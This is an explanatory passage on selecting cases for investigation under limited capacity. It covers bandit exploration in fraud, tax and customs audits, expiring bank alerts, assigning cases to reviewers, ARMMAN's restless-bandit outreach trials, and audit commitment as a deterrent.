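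Another option is to assume a range for the probability of each missing outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues train on an upper bound for the loss on unobserved cases. The resulting error in each round of retraining is limited by the share of cases without outcomes times the average width of their ranges. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched training with complete outcomes. The method assumes that the true probabilities lie within the ranges, which a team can't confirm without checking some of those cases.

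### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Random checks can waste effort on cases the team already understands. Multi-armed bandit methods, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, instead direct checks to where the uncertainty is greatest.

An optimistic method ranks each type by a high but plausible estimate of its fraud rate. If the insurer initially considers every fraud rate equally likely, its ten clean type 2 claims give an estimate of 8%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Two standard deviations above the estimate is 24% for type 2 and 12% for type 1, whose rate the insurer knows much better. The insurer therefore checks type 2 and discovers its mistake. If only 2% of type 2 claims were fraudulent, it would typically stop checking them after about 20 checks, at a cost of about €1,600.

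Thompson sampling draws a random fraud rate for each type from its range of plausible values and checks the type with the highest draw. Here, it would check type 2 about 31% of the time at first, and that share would rise or fall as outcomes came in. Both methods depend on accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty.

Revelas and colleagues found that Thompson sampling quickly identified claims with high fraud rates but estimated low rates poorly, because it seldom selected those claims. These poor estimates matter more for estimating total fraud than for catching it. The simulation favoured their own method, which was given the correct formula for fraud and had to estimate only one number, while Thompson sampling had to estimate 50 rates.

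Soemers and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, used a bandit method to choose which card payments to check. A decision tree groups payments with similar expected payoffs, and the method balances checks of promising groups against checks of uncertain ones. On real data and in a simulation where fraudsters changed their behaviour, its total payoff was higher than that of commonly used models trained offline, particularly when fraud patterns changed.

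*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds resource limits. Each choice brings an unknown payoff and uses an unknown amount of one or more resources, and work stops when any resource runs out. One of the paper's methods gives each resource a weight that rises as the resource is used up. It then divides the highest plausible payoff for each type of case by the lowest plausible weighted resource use, and picks the type with the highest ratio. When hours are the only limited resource, this is the payoff-per-hour rule, calculated with the highest plausible payoff and the lowest plausible duration.

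Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of the best possible total that this method gives up is at most

√(m/B) + √(m/V).

Here m is the number of types, B is the budget divided by the most one case can use, and V is the best total payoff divided by the largest payoff from one case. If B and V both quadruple, the limit halves. But if the best total is €90,000 and a single case can bring in €9,000, V is 10, and with ten types the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee also requires the average payoff and budget use of each type to stay the same over time.

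### Revenue and the tax gap at the IRS

The IRS wants its audits to recover unpaid tax, but it must also estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both.

The IRS currently audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year through its National Research Program, and uses the results to estimate the tax gap and train its main risk model. It separately audits returns that look suspicious, but doesn't use those results to train that model or to estimate misreported individual income.

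Henderson and colleagues treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the outcome of every return. Each simulated year had over 10,000 returns, of which a method could audit 600. A random forest used 500 features to predict the extra tax due. Results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could use only audits from 2006, and every method began with two years of random audits. They repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

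Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), first converts each return's predicted extra tax, r, into a weight such as exp(αr). A larger α puts more emphasis on revenue. ABS then groups returns with similar weights into bins and draws a bin with probability proportional to its average weight. Three bins with average weights of 1, 3 and 6 would get 10%, 30% and 60% of the draws. Finally, it picks a return at random from the chosen bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson formula gives an unbiased estimate of the average extra tax due. ABS can also guarantee each bin a minimum chance of being drawn, which stabilises the estimate.

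The table compares ABS with three other methods: optimism, auditing only the highest predictions, and reserving a 10% share for random audits. Bias and spread (a standard deviation) are percentages of the true average.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimism | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
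| 10% random, estimate from model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random audits | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| ABS, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

ABS found about 5% less tax than auditing the returns with the highest predictions, but the confidence intervals for all the targeted methods overlap. It clearly beat random audits, finding more than three times as much tax and auditing fewer people who owed little or nothing.

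The case for using ABS to estimate the tax gap is weaker. The typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 25% for the steadier version of ABS and about 10% for the model-based estimate with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies often need a guarantee that their estimates are unbiased, and guidelines from 2018 required statistically valid estimates. An agency that needs this guarantee has good reason to use ABS, but one that only wants the smallest error might prefer the model-based estimate.

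Auditing the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax. This seems to contradict the insurance example, but the method started with 1,200 random audits, and the mix of returns changed from year to year. It could also audit about 6% of returns, far more than the IRS can, and Henderson and colleagues caution that it may explore too little in a larger population. Optimism led to more audits of people with high incomes without finding more tax, probably because predictions for them have larger errors. Extra audits reduce uncertainty caused by a lack of data but not the natural variation between taxpayers, and the optimistic method couldn't distinguish between them.

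### Customs inspections when trade changes

Pure targeting did much worse in some customs experiments. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all goods, so the researchers knew what any selection would have found. They simulated gradually reducing inspections to 10% of goods and retrained the model every week.

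In a country labelled T, pure targeting collected 16% of the revenue that perfect selection would have collected. Using a tenth of the inspections for random checks raised this to 57%, and more sophisticated exploration methods added at most one more percentage point. The gains from random checks were small in country M (from 60% to 62%) and country N (from 83% to 84%). On a synthetic data set covering one year, random checks slightly reduced revenue.

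The failure in T arose partly because the model flags importers with a high rate of past fraud, and an importer whom nobody has inspected has no such record. Over five years, pure targeting inspected 410,949 items from only 1,392 importers. With exploration, the targeted inspections alone covered 7,944 importers. Goods targeted only by the system with exploration were fraudulent 36% of the time, compared with 6% for goods targeted only by the system without it and a country average of 8%. One importer had brought in 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory check exposed him and the system began to catch his later frauds.

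A follow-up study, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), used a different model, added a fourth country, C, and tried exploration shares from 0% to 100%. The best share was 20% in C, 10% in T and zero in M and N. In C, pure targeting was best until trade patterns changed in 2018.

Mai and colleagues also propose ADAPT, a method that adjusts the share over time. It sets a range for the share based on how much new declarations differ from recent ones, then chooses within that range according to which shares have worked well. The table shows average revenue over the whole period as a percentage of what a perfect selection would have yielded. The best fixed share is the one with the best results in the last six months, which a customs office couldn't know in advance.

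| Country | Pure targeting | Random only | ADAPT | Best fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26% | 10% | 28% | 28% |
| T | 14% | 10% | 44% | 44% |
| M | 62% | 2% | 56% | 62% |
| N | 74% | 10% | 71% | 74% |

ADAPT tripled revenue in T, but reduced it by about 9% in M and 4% in N, where exploration wasn't needed. During the last two years in T, pure targeting brought in slightly less revenue than random inspection. These results are strong evidence that a model can fail without exploration, but not that every office should set aside the same share of inspections for exploration.

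The models' features may also explain why pure targeting did better in the IRS simulation. The tax model used amounts reported on each return, so an audit of one person helped predict the results for others with similar returns. The customs model relied partly on importers' own records, and inspecting one importer reveals little about another's record.

Random inspections are also useful for comparing models. *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes a registered trial that compares Pakistan's current customs risk software with a possible replacement. The trial sends about 8,400 randomly chosen declarations for full inspection, including some that the current software rates as low risk. The officers don't see the original ratings, so that the ratings don't influence how hard they look.

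### Late outcomes and missed fraud

Many outcomes arrive late. If only 40% of card frauds come to light within a week, last week's payments will seem to contain 60% less fraud than they really do. A team can wait until most outcomes are known before using the data, but then its model will be slower to detect new kinds of fraud. Or it can correct for the usual reporting delay, as long as new frauds come to light about as quickly as old ones.

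Delays also make exploration more expensive. Until the first results arrive, the optimistic insurer would use all 100 daily checks on type 2. If only 2% of those claims were fraudulent, this would cost €8,000 a day. Thompson sampling with a new draw for each check would send only about 31 checks a day to type 2, costing about €2,500 a day. A team that waits a long time for outcomes therefore has reason to randomise or to cap the number of exploratory checks.

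Even an investigated case may be recorded with the wrong outcome. Suppose 20% of one type of return is fraudulent and auditors detect 90% of those frauds, while 40% of another type is fraudulent and auditors detect only 30%. The recorded fraud rates will be 18% and 12%. If the frauds involve equal sums, the office should still prioritize audits of the first type, because an undetected fraud brings in nothing. But the second type has twice as much fraud, so better training or a different kind of audit may be worthwhile.

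Research on positive and unlabelled data treats recorded frauds as reliable and all other cases as unknown. To find the true fraud rate, an analyst divides the recorded rate by the chance of detecting a fraud, which gives 12% ÷ 0.3 = 40% for the second type. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which this chance depends on the case's features. An office could estimate the chance of detection by having specialists re-examine a random sample of closed cases. In the example, they would find fraud in about 32% of the second type's apparently clean returns if they missed nothing.

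Auditors can miss fraud even when returns are chosen at random. The IRS adjusts its tax gap estimates for misreporting that audits are unlikely to find. Henderson and colleagues leave out these adjustments, so their estimates are unbiased only for the unpaid tax that audits detect.

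## Cases that arrive over time and the people who review them

In the earlier sections, teams mostly chose from a complete list, but alerts, claims and patients usually arrive one at a time. A team that spends its last free hour on a mediocre case at noon can't check a better one that arrives at four. Results also depend on the reviewers, who differ in skill, make mistakes and get tired.

### Holding a slot for a better case

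In 1972, Derman, Lieberman and Ross studied the choice between accepting a case and waiting. In their problem, as *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) restates it, n cases arrive one after another, with payoffs drawn independently from known distributions. The team has n workers of different values and must assign each case to one of them before seeing the next. A worker with value p earns pY from a case with payoff Y, so assigning a case to a worker with value zero amounts to rejecting it.

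The best policy divides the range of possible payoffs into as many intervals as there are cases left. A case in the top interval goes to the best remaining worker, a case in the next interval to the second best, and so on. The boundaries depend on the distribution of payoffs and the number of cases still to come, but not on the workers' values. If the team knew every payoff in advance, it would give the case with the highest payoff to the most reliable worker. When cases arrive over time, it assigns each one by its likely rank instead.

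With only one free slot, the team can find the lowest payoff worth accepting by working backwards from the last case. Suppose payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The last case is worth 0.5 on average, so the team should accept the first of two cases only if its payoff exceeds 0.5. That happens half the time, with an average payoff of 0.75. Otherwise, the team takes the last case, which averages 0.5. Two cases are therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is the minimum for accepting the first of three. In general, if the remaining cases are worth V, adding one before them raises the value to (1 + V²)/2. Repeating this calculation gives a minimum of 0.85 for the first of ten cases.

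More free slots lower the minimum. A team with two slots and three cases to come can accept a first case worth y and expect y + 0.625 in total, or reject it and expect 1 from the other two, so it should accept a first case worth more than 0.375. The minimum works like a required return per hour, except that it changes during the day. It falls as the remaining cases run out and jumps when the team fills a slot.

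Suppose each arrival is equally likely to be any of the six invented cases and the team has one slot. With three arrivals left, including the present one, waiting is worth €257, so the team should accept C or D. With four left, waiting is worth €301, so it should accept only C.

A real team rarely knows how many cases will come. Later work, cited in *Optimal Policies for the Sequential Stochastic Threshold Assignment Problem* (2018), covers random deadlines and an unknown number of jobs. Dependence between cases is harder to handle. If a data breach causes a wave of large frauds, a minimum case value based on ordinary days will be too low, and the team will fill its slots before the best cases arrive.

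### Alerts that expire

Many cases can wait a little for a decision, so they form a queue. A bank must decide on a suspicious Pix transfer within its 30- or 60-minute holding period. Zeimarani and colleagues built the simulator PixSim to test rules for managing such a queue.

PixSim generates about 36 million transfers a month between 1.08 million accounts, and a boosted-tree model scores each one. A rule then passes the transfer, holds it for an analyst or blocks it. The simulator values the harm of blocking a genuine transfer at R$50 plus 2% of the amount. Analysts review held transfers in order of arrival, taking a median of six minutes each. If nobody decides in time, the transfer settles by default. An analyst stops 85% of frauds from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those in which a scammer has talked the customer into paying, and wrongly refuses 3% of genuine transfers.

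Each parameter comes from an official document, was adjusted to match one figure published by the central bank, or appears on a list of assumptions. With four adjusted parameters, PixSim recovers 9.6% of contested money under the 2025 rules, close to the actual 9.0%. After the rules changed in February 2026, it recovers 11.4%, compared with an actual 14.2%, and Zeimarani and colleagues did not correct this larger error. Every result about staffing depends on assumptions about the analysts' speed and accuracy.

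The table shows the share of victims' money lost under four rules. The hourly cap holds transfers above a fixed score, up to a maximum number per hour. Threshold-and-block also holds transfers above a fixed score, and blocks those above a higher one without review. The queue-aware rule raises the score needed for a hold as the queue grows, and blocks nothing automatically.

| Rule | Six analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | Six analysts, even shifts | Three analysts, matched shifts |
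|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 78.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Hourly cap | 40.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Threshold-and-block | 12.1% | 27.1% | 32.0% |
| Queue-aware | 22.1% | 26.7% | 31.4% |

Matching shifts to alert arrivals, without changing total hours, reduced the share of expired alerts under threshold-and-block from 52% to 2%. If 40 alerts an hour arrive during a 12-hour day and 10 an hour at night, a team that can review 25 an hour around the clock has enough time for all 600, but at least 170 or so will expire because daytime alerts can't wait until night. Changing the schedule costs far less than hiring analysts or building a better model, so a team with expiring alerts should try it first.

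With six analysts, threshold-and-block loses ten percentage points less than the queue-aware rule, because it stops the most obvious frauds without using analysts' time or risking that an analyst lets them through. With three analysts, this advantage disappears, and the difference is 0.6 points in favour of the queue-aware rule, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 3.0. In early runs with four analysts, the queue-aware rule seemed better, but ten new runs did not confirm this.

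The fixed rule does badly with a small team because it holds as many transfers as it would with a larger one. With three analysts, 77% of its alerts expire, compared with 12% for the queue-aware rule. A lack of hours explains only part of this. The simulator's standard alert stream would keep five analysts busy, so three should be able to review about 60% of it. The other expiries probably happen because analysts who work in order of arrival reach each alert just before its deadline, and the transfer settles while they are still reviewing it. Skipping alerts with only a few minutes left might let analysts finish many of the others in time, but none of the tested rules does this.

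The comparison also assumes that every bank in the country uses the same rule. Thieves usually forward stolen money through several accounts, and in the simulation a rule can stop these later transfers too. With three analysts, threshold-and-block stops 24% of victims' money at the first transfer and keeps another 27% recoverable by stopping a later one. The queue-aware rule stops 40% at the first transfer and 16% later. A bank acting alone can count only on the money it stops at the first transfer, so one that is short of analysts has more reason to prefer the queue-aware rule than the combined figures suggest.

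The losses in the table depend on an accurate model, and nobody publishes how accurate banks' real models are. With a weaker model (AUC 0.82), threshold-and-block loses 57% of victims' money, about a quarter less than passing everything. Weak models can also make the rules fail entirely, because they give many transfers the same maximum score. The queue-aware rule then cannot raise its threshold enough, and 99% of its alerts expire. With the weakest model, threshold-and-block wrongly refused 423,000 transfers in 20 days, causing harm worth more than seven times the money at stake.

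### Matching cases to reviewers

PixSim treats all analysts as equally good. If they differ, the team has to decide who reviews which case as well as which cases to review. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging case 1 correctly and a 90% chance for case 2, Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If Ana takes case 1, where she is more accurate, Ben gets case 2 and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

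Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, apply this idea to fraud alerts. Their method, DeCCaF, trains one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether a given analyst will judge a given case correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is all that most companies have. If xᵢⱼ is 1 when case i goes to reviewer j and 0 otherwise, DeCCaF chooses the assignment that maximises

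Σᵢ Σⱼ P(j judges i correctly) xᵢⱼ.

Each case must go to exactly one reviewer, counting the fraud model as a reviewer. Reviewer j must get exactly Hⱼ cases, where Hⱼ can change from day to day without retraining. Alves and colleagues solve this assignment problem with a general search program and a time limit, but standard assignment algorithms can solve it exactly and quickly.

DeCCaF was tested on a public set of a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between the fraud model and nine simulated analysts, whose chances of error depended on the application's features. The six test scenarios differed in their alert rates and in the weight given to false alarms relative to missed frauds. In one scenario with a typical weighting, counting each missed fraud as 1, weighted errors per 100 alerts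 came to 4.58 when the fraud model decided everything, 4.0 when alerts went to reviewers at random and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

Across the six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the penalty from errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main competing method in five of them. In the sixth, where false alarms carried a very small penalty, it was no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling all analysts together helps. However, unlike DeCCaF, the competing method sent each case to the best reviewer who still had room. This is the mistake in the example with Ana and Ben, and it could explain much of the gap.

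DeCCaF's objective also has a weakness when missed frauds and false alarms have different costs, because it adds up probabilities across cases as if every case mattered equally. Giving missed frauds more weight in training helps DeCCaF compare reviewers for the same case, but doesn't correct this. If a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, a case with a 50% chance of fraud has about five times as much at stake as one with a 5% chance. Multiplying each probability by the amount at stake would direct the best reviewers to the cases where their skill saves the most.

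No real analysts took part in these tests. FiFAR, a data set the same group published in 2025, also relies on simulated experts, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. Real analysts' mistakes may be harder to predict than those a formula generates. Alves and colleagues point out that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured performance then suffers. They suggest regularly assigning each analyst some cases at random, which would make evaluation fairer and provide better data for retraining.

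Reviewers can also become less accurate during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) proposes FALCON, a method that decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image. It keeps count of how many images the person has already handled. In one of the paper's examples, the person's accuracy over a 100-image session starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five images, drops to 85% after about 38 and then declines towards 70%.

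FALCON maximises the number of correct answers while keeping the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit. During training, a penalty for exceeding the upper limit rises until the workload stays within it. Each image given to the person also affects later ones. Suppose the person would be right about the next image 95% of the time and the AI 93%. If reviewing it lowers the person's accuracy by half a percentage point on each of ten later images, the team gains 0.02 correct answers now and loses 0.05 later, on average, so the AI should handle it.

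Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections, including tissue samples and photographs labelled by emotion. It was more accurate than four existing methods at every division of work between person and AI. But the person was simulated, with fatigue curves of the kind FALCON was designed to handle, while the other methods assumed constant accuracy. The simulated person also recovered only between sessions, so the tests don't show whether a short break would help more than dividing the work better. A fraud team could start by checking whether its analysts' error rates rise during a shift.

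### People whose state changes between contacts

In health outreach, the same people stay on the list for months, and their behaviour changes whether or not anyone contacts them. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a few hundred of the many thousands of women each week to encourage them.

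Researchers model this as a restless bandit. Each woman is in one of two states, listening or not listening, and ARMMAN counts her as listening in a week if she hears at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The chance that she listens next week depends on her current state and whether she gets a call, which gives four probabilities for each woman. The model is called restless because her state can change even in weeks without a call. The aim is to choose K women to call each week to maximise the total weeks of listening, with later weeks counting slightly less.

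Finding the best policy for thousands of women is intractable, so most researchers use a shortcut that Whittle proposed in 1988. They consider each woman separately and suppose that the programme earns a bonus for every week it doesn't call her. Her Whittle index is the bonus at which calling her and not calling her are equally good, so a high index means that a call is worth a lot. Each week, the programme calls the K women with the highest indices.

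With two states, the index takes three steps to calculate. Let p₀ be the chance that a woman who isn't listening will listen next week if she isn't called, and a₀ the chance if she is. Let p₁ be the chance that a woman who is listening will still be listening next week if she isn't called, and β the weight of next week relative to this week.

First, find the value D of having her in the listening state instead of the other. She provides one week of listening now, and her chance of listening next week is higher by p₁ − p₀, so D = 1 + β(p₁ − p₀)D, or

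D = 1 / [1 − β(p₁ − p₀)].

Second, multiply D by the increase in her chance of listening that a call brings, and by β because the gain starts next week. This gives the index of a woman who isn't listening:

β(a₀ − p₀)D.

This formula holds if a call helps women who aren't listening at least as much as it helps those who are. The third step is to rank the women by their indices. The table compares two invented women who aren't listening, with β = 0.9.

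| | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of continuing once she listens | 60% | 90% |
| Value of having her listen (D) | 1.10 | 4.26 |
| Whittle index | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Suppose a programme must decide which of two women to call first after both have stopped listening to its messages. A call raises the first woman's chance of listening next week by more, but she often returns without one and soon stops again. The second rarely returns without a call and usually keeps listening once she does, so the programme should call her first. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues simulated populations with both kinds of women. Choosing calls by next week's gain alone sometimes did worse than choosing at random, while the Whittle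 index, which also accounts for later weeks, did consistently well.

### The trials with ARMMAN

Mate and colleagues also ran a trial with 23,003 women in 2021. They estimated the four probabilities from 4,238 earlier participants, whom they sorted into 40 groups with similar behaviour because no participant had enough calls on record for an individual estimate. They randomly assigned the new participants to three groups. One got no extra calls, one got calls in order of enrolment, and one got calls according to the Whittle index. The last two groups each received about 225 calls a week for seven weeks.

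The main measure was the cumulative drop in engagement. Each week, the researchers counted how many fewer women were listening than at the start, and they added these numbers up over the seven weeks. The total was 1,944 without extra calls. Calls in order of enrolment prevented 101 of these drops (5.2%), which could easily be chance. Calls by Whittle index prevented 622 (32.0%, p = 0.044), or about 0.4 additional weeks of listening per call, compared with 0.06 for calls in order of enrolment. The difference between the two methods is less certain (p = 0.098).

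A second trial tested decision-focused training. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of neural network in two ways on data from 19,000 women. The two-stage version learned to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible. The decision-focused version used a method from *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). This method converts the predicted probabilities into Whittle indices, uses the indices to choose which women to call, and estimates from past records how much women would have listened under that choice. Training adjusts the network to raise this estimate. The method replaces the abrupt cut-off at K women with a smooth one so that small adjustments are possible.

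The trial had three groups of 3,000 women. Two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, allocated using different versions of the model, and the third group got none.

| Group | Drops prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |

The trial favours decision-focused training but doesn't establish that it is better, because one significant result and one insignificant result don't make the difference between them significant. The reported regression results imply a standard error of about 0.084 drops per woman for each comparison with the no-call group. Since the three groups are equally large, a direct comparison of the other two should have about the same error. The difference between them is 379 drops, or 0.126 per woman. That is 1.5 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value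 of about 0.13.

Verma and colleagues found significant differences in how women's listening changed after a call. Women in the decision-focused group listened to messages for an average of 17 seconds longer, compared with 7 seconds in the two-stage group. But the two models chose different women, and some of those who had just stopped listening would have started again without a call. A model that picks more of these women will show a larger improvement even if its calls have no greater effect.

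As one would expect, the decision-focused model's probabilities were less accurate overall than the two-stage model's, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.25, but slightly more accurate for the women most worth calling. When the researchers used behaviour during the trial to work out whom each model should have called, 41% of the decision-focused model's choices were right, compared with 22% of the two-stage model's. This resembles the earlier example in which an imperfect model gains by concentrating on the top of the list.

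ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) in *Decisions and Deployment*. In the later version, each woman could get only one call. The index doesn't fully account for this limit, because it assumes a call this week leaves future calls available. The programme also has to consider whether to save the call for a week when it would help more, just as a team with one free slot has to consider whether to hold it for later.

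Listening is useful only if it changes what mothers do. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in a trial with 34,453 registered women, half of whom were eligible for calls. They also ran the selection model on the control group, without making calls, to compare women who got a call with similar women the model would have chosen. Average listening rose by 3.6% after the calls and fell by 8.5% in the control group.

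About 1,550 women then answered a 23-question survey. The paper highlights three of the questions, using data from the first two of its three cohorts. After the calls, 30.6% of mothers were still taking calcium, compared with 24.4% in the control group (p = 0.041), and 28.3% were still taking iron, compared with 23.4% (p = 0.098). On a question about the baby's weight at birth, mothers scored 83.6%, compared with 76.6% in the control group (p = 0.008).

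This is weak evidence that the calls improved health behaviour. With 23 questions, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The third cohort showed no significant differences, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its higher listening rates. The survey also left out women in the treatment group who hadn't answered the health worker's call, about 23% of those selected, but couldn't exclude similar women from the control group. Women who answer such calls may be more likely to take their supplements anyway.

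## Offenders who respond to the selection rule

In the earlier examples, the probability of fraud didn't depend on how the team picked its cases. But if people know that a tax office never audits small claims, they have a reason to file small false ones. When offenders respond to the rule, an audit policy also prevents fraud among people the office never audits. This benefit doesn't appear in records of past investigations.

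### When the risk of an audit deters cheating

Suppose someone gains g by cheating. If an audit catches her, she loses the gain and pays a fine f. With an audit probability of p, cheating brings her

(1 − p)g − pf

on average. This is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + f).

With a gain of €100 and a fine of €300, a 25% chance of an audit is enough to deter cheating. If audits detect only 80% of cheating, the chance has to be about 31%.

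Now suppose that 100 such people face an office with 20 audits. If everyone has the same 20% chance of an audit, cheating brings in €20 on average, so all 100 cheat. The office can instead commit to a 25% chance for 80 people and tell everyone who is in this group. Those 80 then stay honest, and only the other 20 cheat. (At exactly 25% people are indifferent, so in practice the chance should be slightly higher.)

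The second plan looks worse in the office's records. With equal chances, every audit finds fraud, and the office collects €8,000 in repaid gains and fines. With the 25% plan, the audits find nothing. If fines count fully as income, both plans cost the office €2,000. With equal chances, it loses €10,000 to cheating and collects €8,000, and with the 25% plan, it loses €2,000 to the 20 cheats who aren't deterred. The second plan is better if the office has trouble collecting fines, or if cheating does harm that money doesn't repair, as in workplace safety.

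The office can choose the 80 people by lot each year, as long as it announces who they are before people decide whether to cheat. Police crackdowns concentrate enforcement similarly. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that random periods of heavy surveillance can be the best strategy for police with a variety of goals, and find support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding.

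An office that knows who has more to gain can deter everyone with fewer audits. If 50 of the 100 people would gain only €50, a 14.3% chance of an audit deters them. Auditing them at that rate and the others at 25% takes about 20 audits.

Higher fines also let the same budget deter more people. With a fine of €900, a 10% chance of an audit is enough to deter someone, so 20 audits could deter 200 people. But auditors sometimes accuse honest people, and a higher fine makes each mistake more harmful. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare prefers the reverse.

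### Known cut-offs

Suppose a tax office audits every deduction above €1,000 and none below. Someone with no right to a deduction can claim €999 at no risk. Lowering the cut-off reduces the amount she can safely claim, but forces the office to audit many more honest people. Auditing every large claim also uses more audits than deterrence requires.

A lottery can make false claims of every size unprofitable. With a fixed fine of €300, the office needs to audit 25% of €100 claims, 50% of €300 claims and 75% of €900 claims. If the fine is three times the false claim, auditing 25% is enough for every size. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a real example of each kind of penalty. Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a 5% chance of detection deters evasion of a $5 toll, but a $100 toll would need a 50% chance.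 China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so in the paper's model a 10% to 20% chance of detection is enough to deter them, whatever the sum.

A short trial of a new cut-off can be misleading, because people need time to learn how to avoid being selected under it. The Cato Institute (2022) argues in a research brief that results from before people have adapted are often not enough to judge enforcement.

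Offenders can exploit predictable timing too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a classic problem in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, and the person being inspected can count them. If a restaurant gets one visit a year and it comes in March, the owner knows there won't be another until January. The inspectorate can avoid this by choosing each month's visits at random, regardless of earlier ones, although the number of visits will then vary.

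According to *Timing of Inspections Predictable*, predictable, periodic inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as in a research project, and random inspections are best when effort mainly delays breakdowns. Workplace safety is closer to the second case.

Verification also affects which information a model can use. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential or overstate her assets. Approval is worth 1 to her, earning the credential costs 0.6, and overstating her assets costs 0.2. Getting caught leaves her 2 worse off than approval would. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of overstating is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she overstates. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so she earns the credential. A lender that verifies assets often enough can keep them in its scoring model, while one that never checks might have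 to drop them.

### Why the office has to commit

Once audits have deterred all cheating, every further audit loses money, so an office that chooses its audits by expected payoff has a reason to stop auditing. If people expect it to stop, they start cheating again.

Suppose 100 customers of an insurer each file a claim they could inflate by €100. An audit costs €40 and stops the overpayment, and a customer caught cheating pays a €300 fine to the government. If fewer than 40 customers inflate their claims, audits cost more than they save, so the insurer doesn't audit and more people cheat. If more than 40 do, auditing every claim saves more than it costs, and nobody wants to cheat. The only stable outcome is 40 inflated claims and a 25% audit rate. The audits then save exactly what they cost, so the insurer still loses €4,000 to fraud.

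If the insurer instead commits to auditing 25% of claims whatever it finds, nobody gains by cheating. It spends €1,000 on 25 audits that find no fraud, and saves €3,000 compared with the uncommitted insurer, which does just as many audits.

A model retrained on the insurer's latest results could undo this, because it would learn that fraud is rare and recommend fewer audits. To prevent that, the insurer has to set a minimum rate of random audits in advance and keep to it, even when the audits seem wasteful. These audits would also provide unbiased data for the model.

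### Insurance claims with red flags

*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) combines deterrence with the risk scores that insurers use. In its model, people differ in how much committing fraud troubles them, which the paper calls their moral cost. Someone files a false claim if the expected benefit outweighs this cost. The insurer sees warning signs, or red flags, on each claim and ranks every combination of flags by how much more common it is among fraudulent claims than honest ones.

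They prove that the insurer should audit every claim above a cut-off in this ranking and none below it. This works despite the problem with known cut-offs because fraudsters in the model can't fully control which flags their claims will raise. Even though the insurer follows a fixed rule, a fraudster can't be sure whether a claim will be audited.

Deterrence lowers the cut-off for auditing a claim. Without deterrence, the cut-off would be the usual cost-based threshold, which is the cost of an audit divided by the amount saved when it finds fraud. An audit at that threshold recovers its cost on average, so any fraud it deters is an additional saving. The insurer should therefore also audit some claims below the threshold, even though those audits lose money before deterrence is counted. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre.

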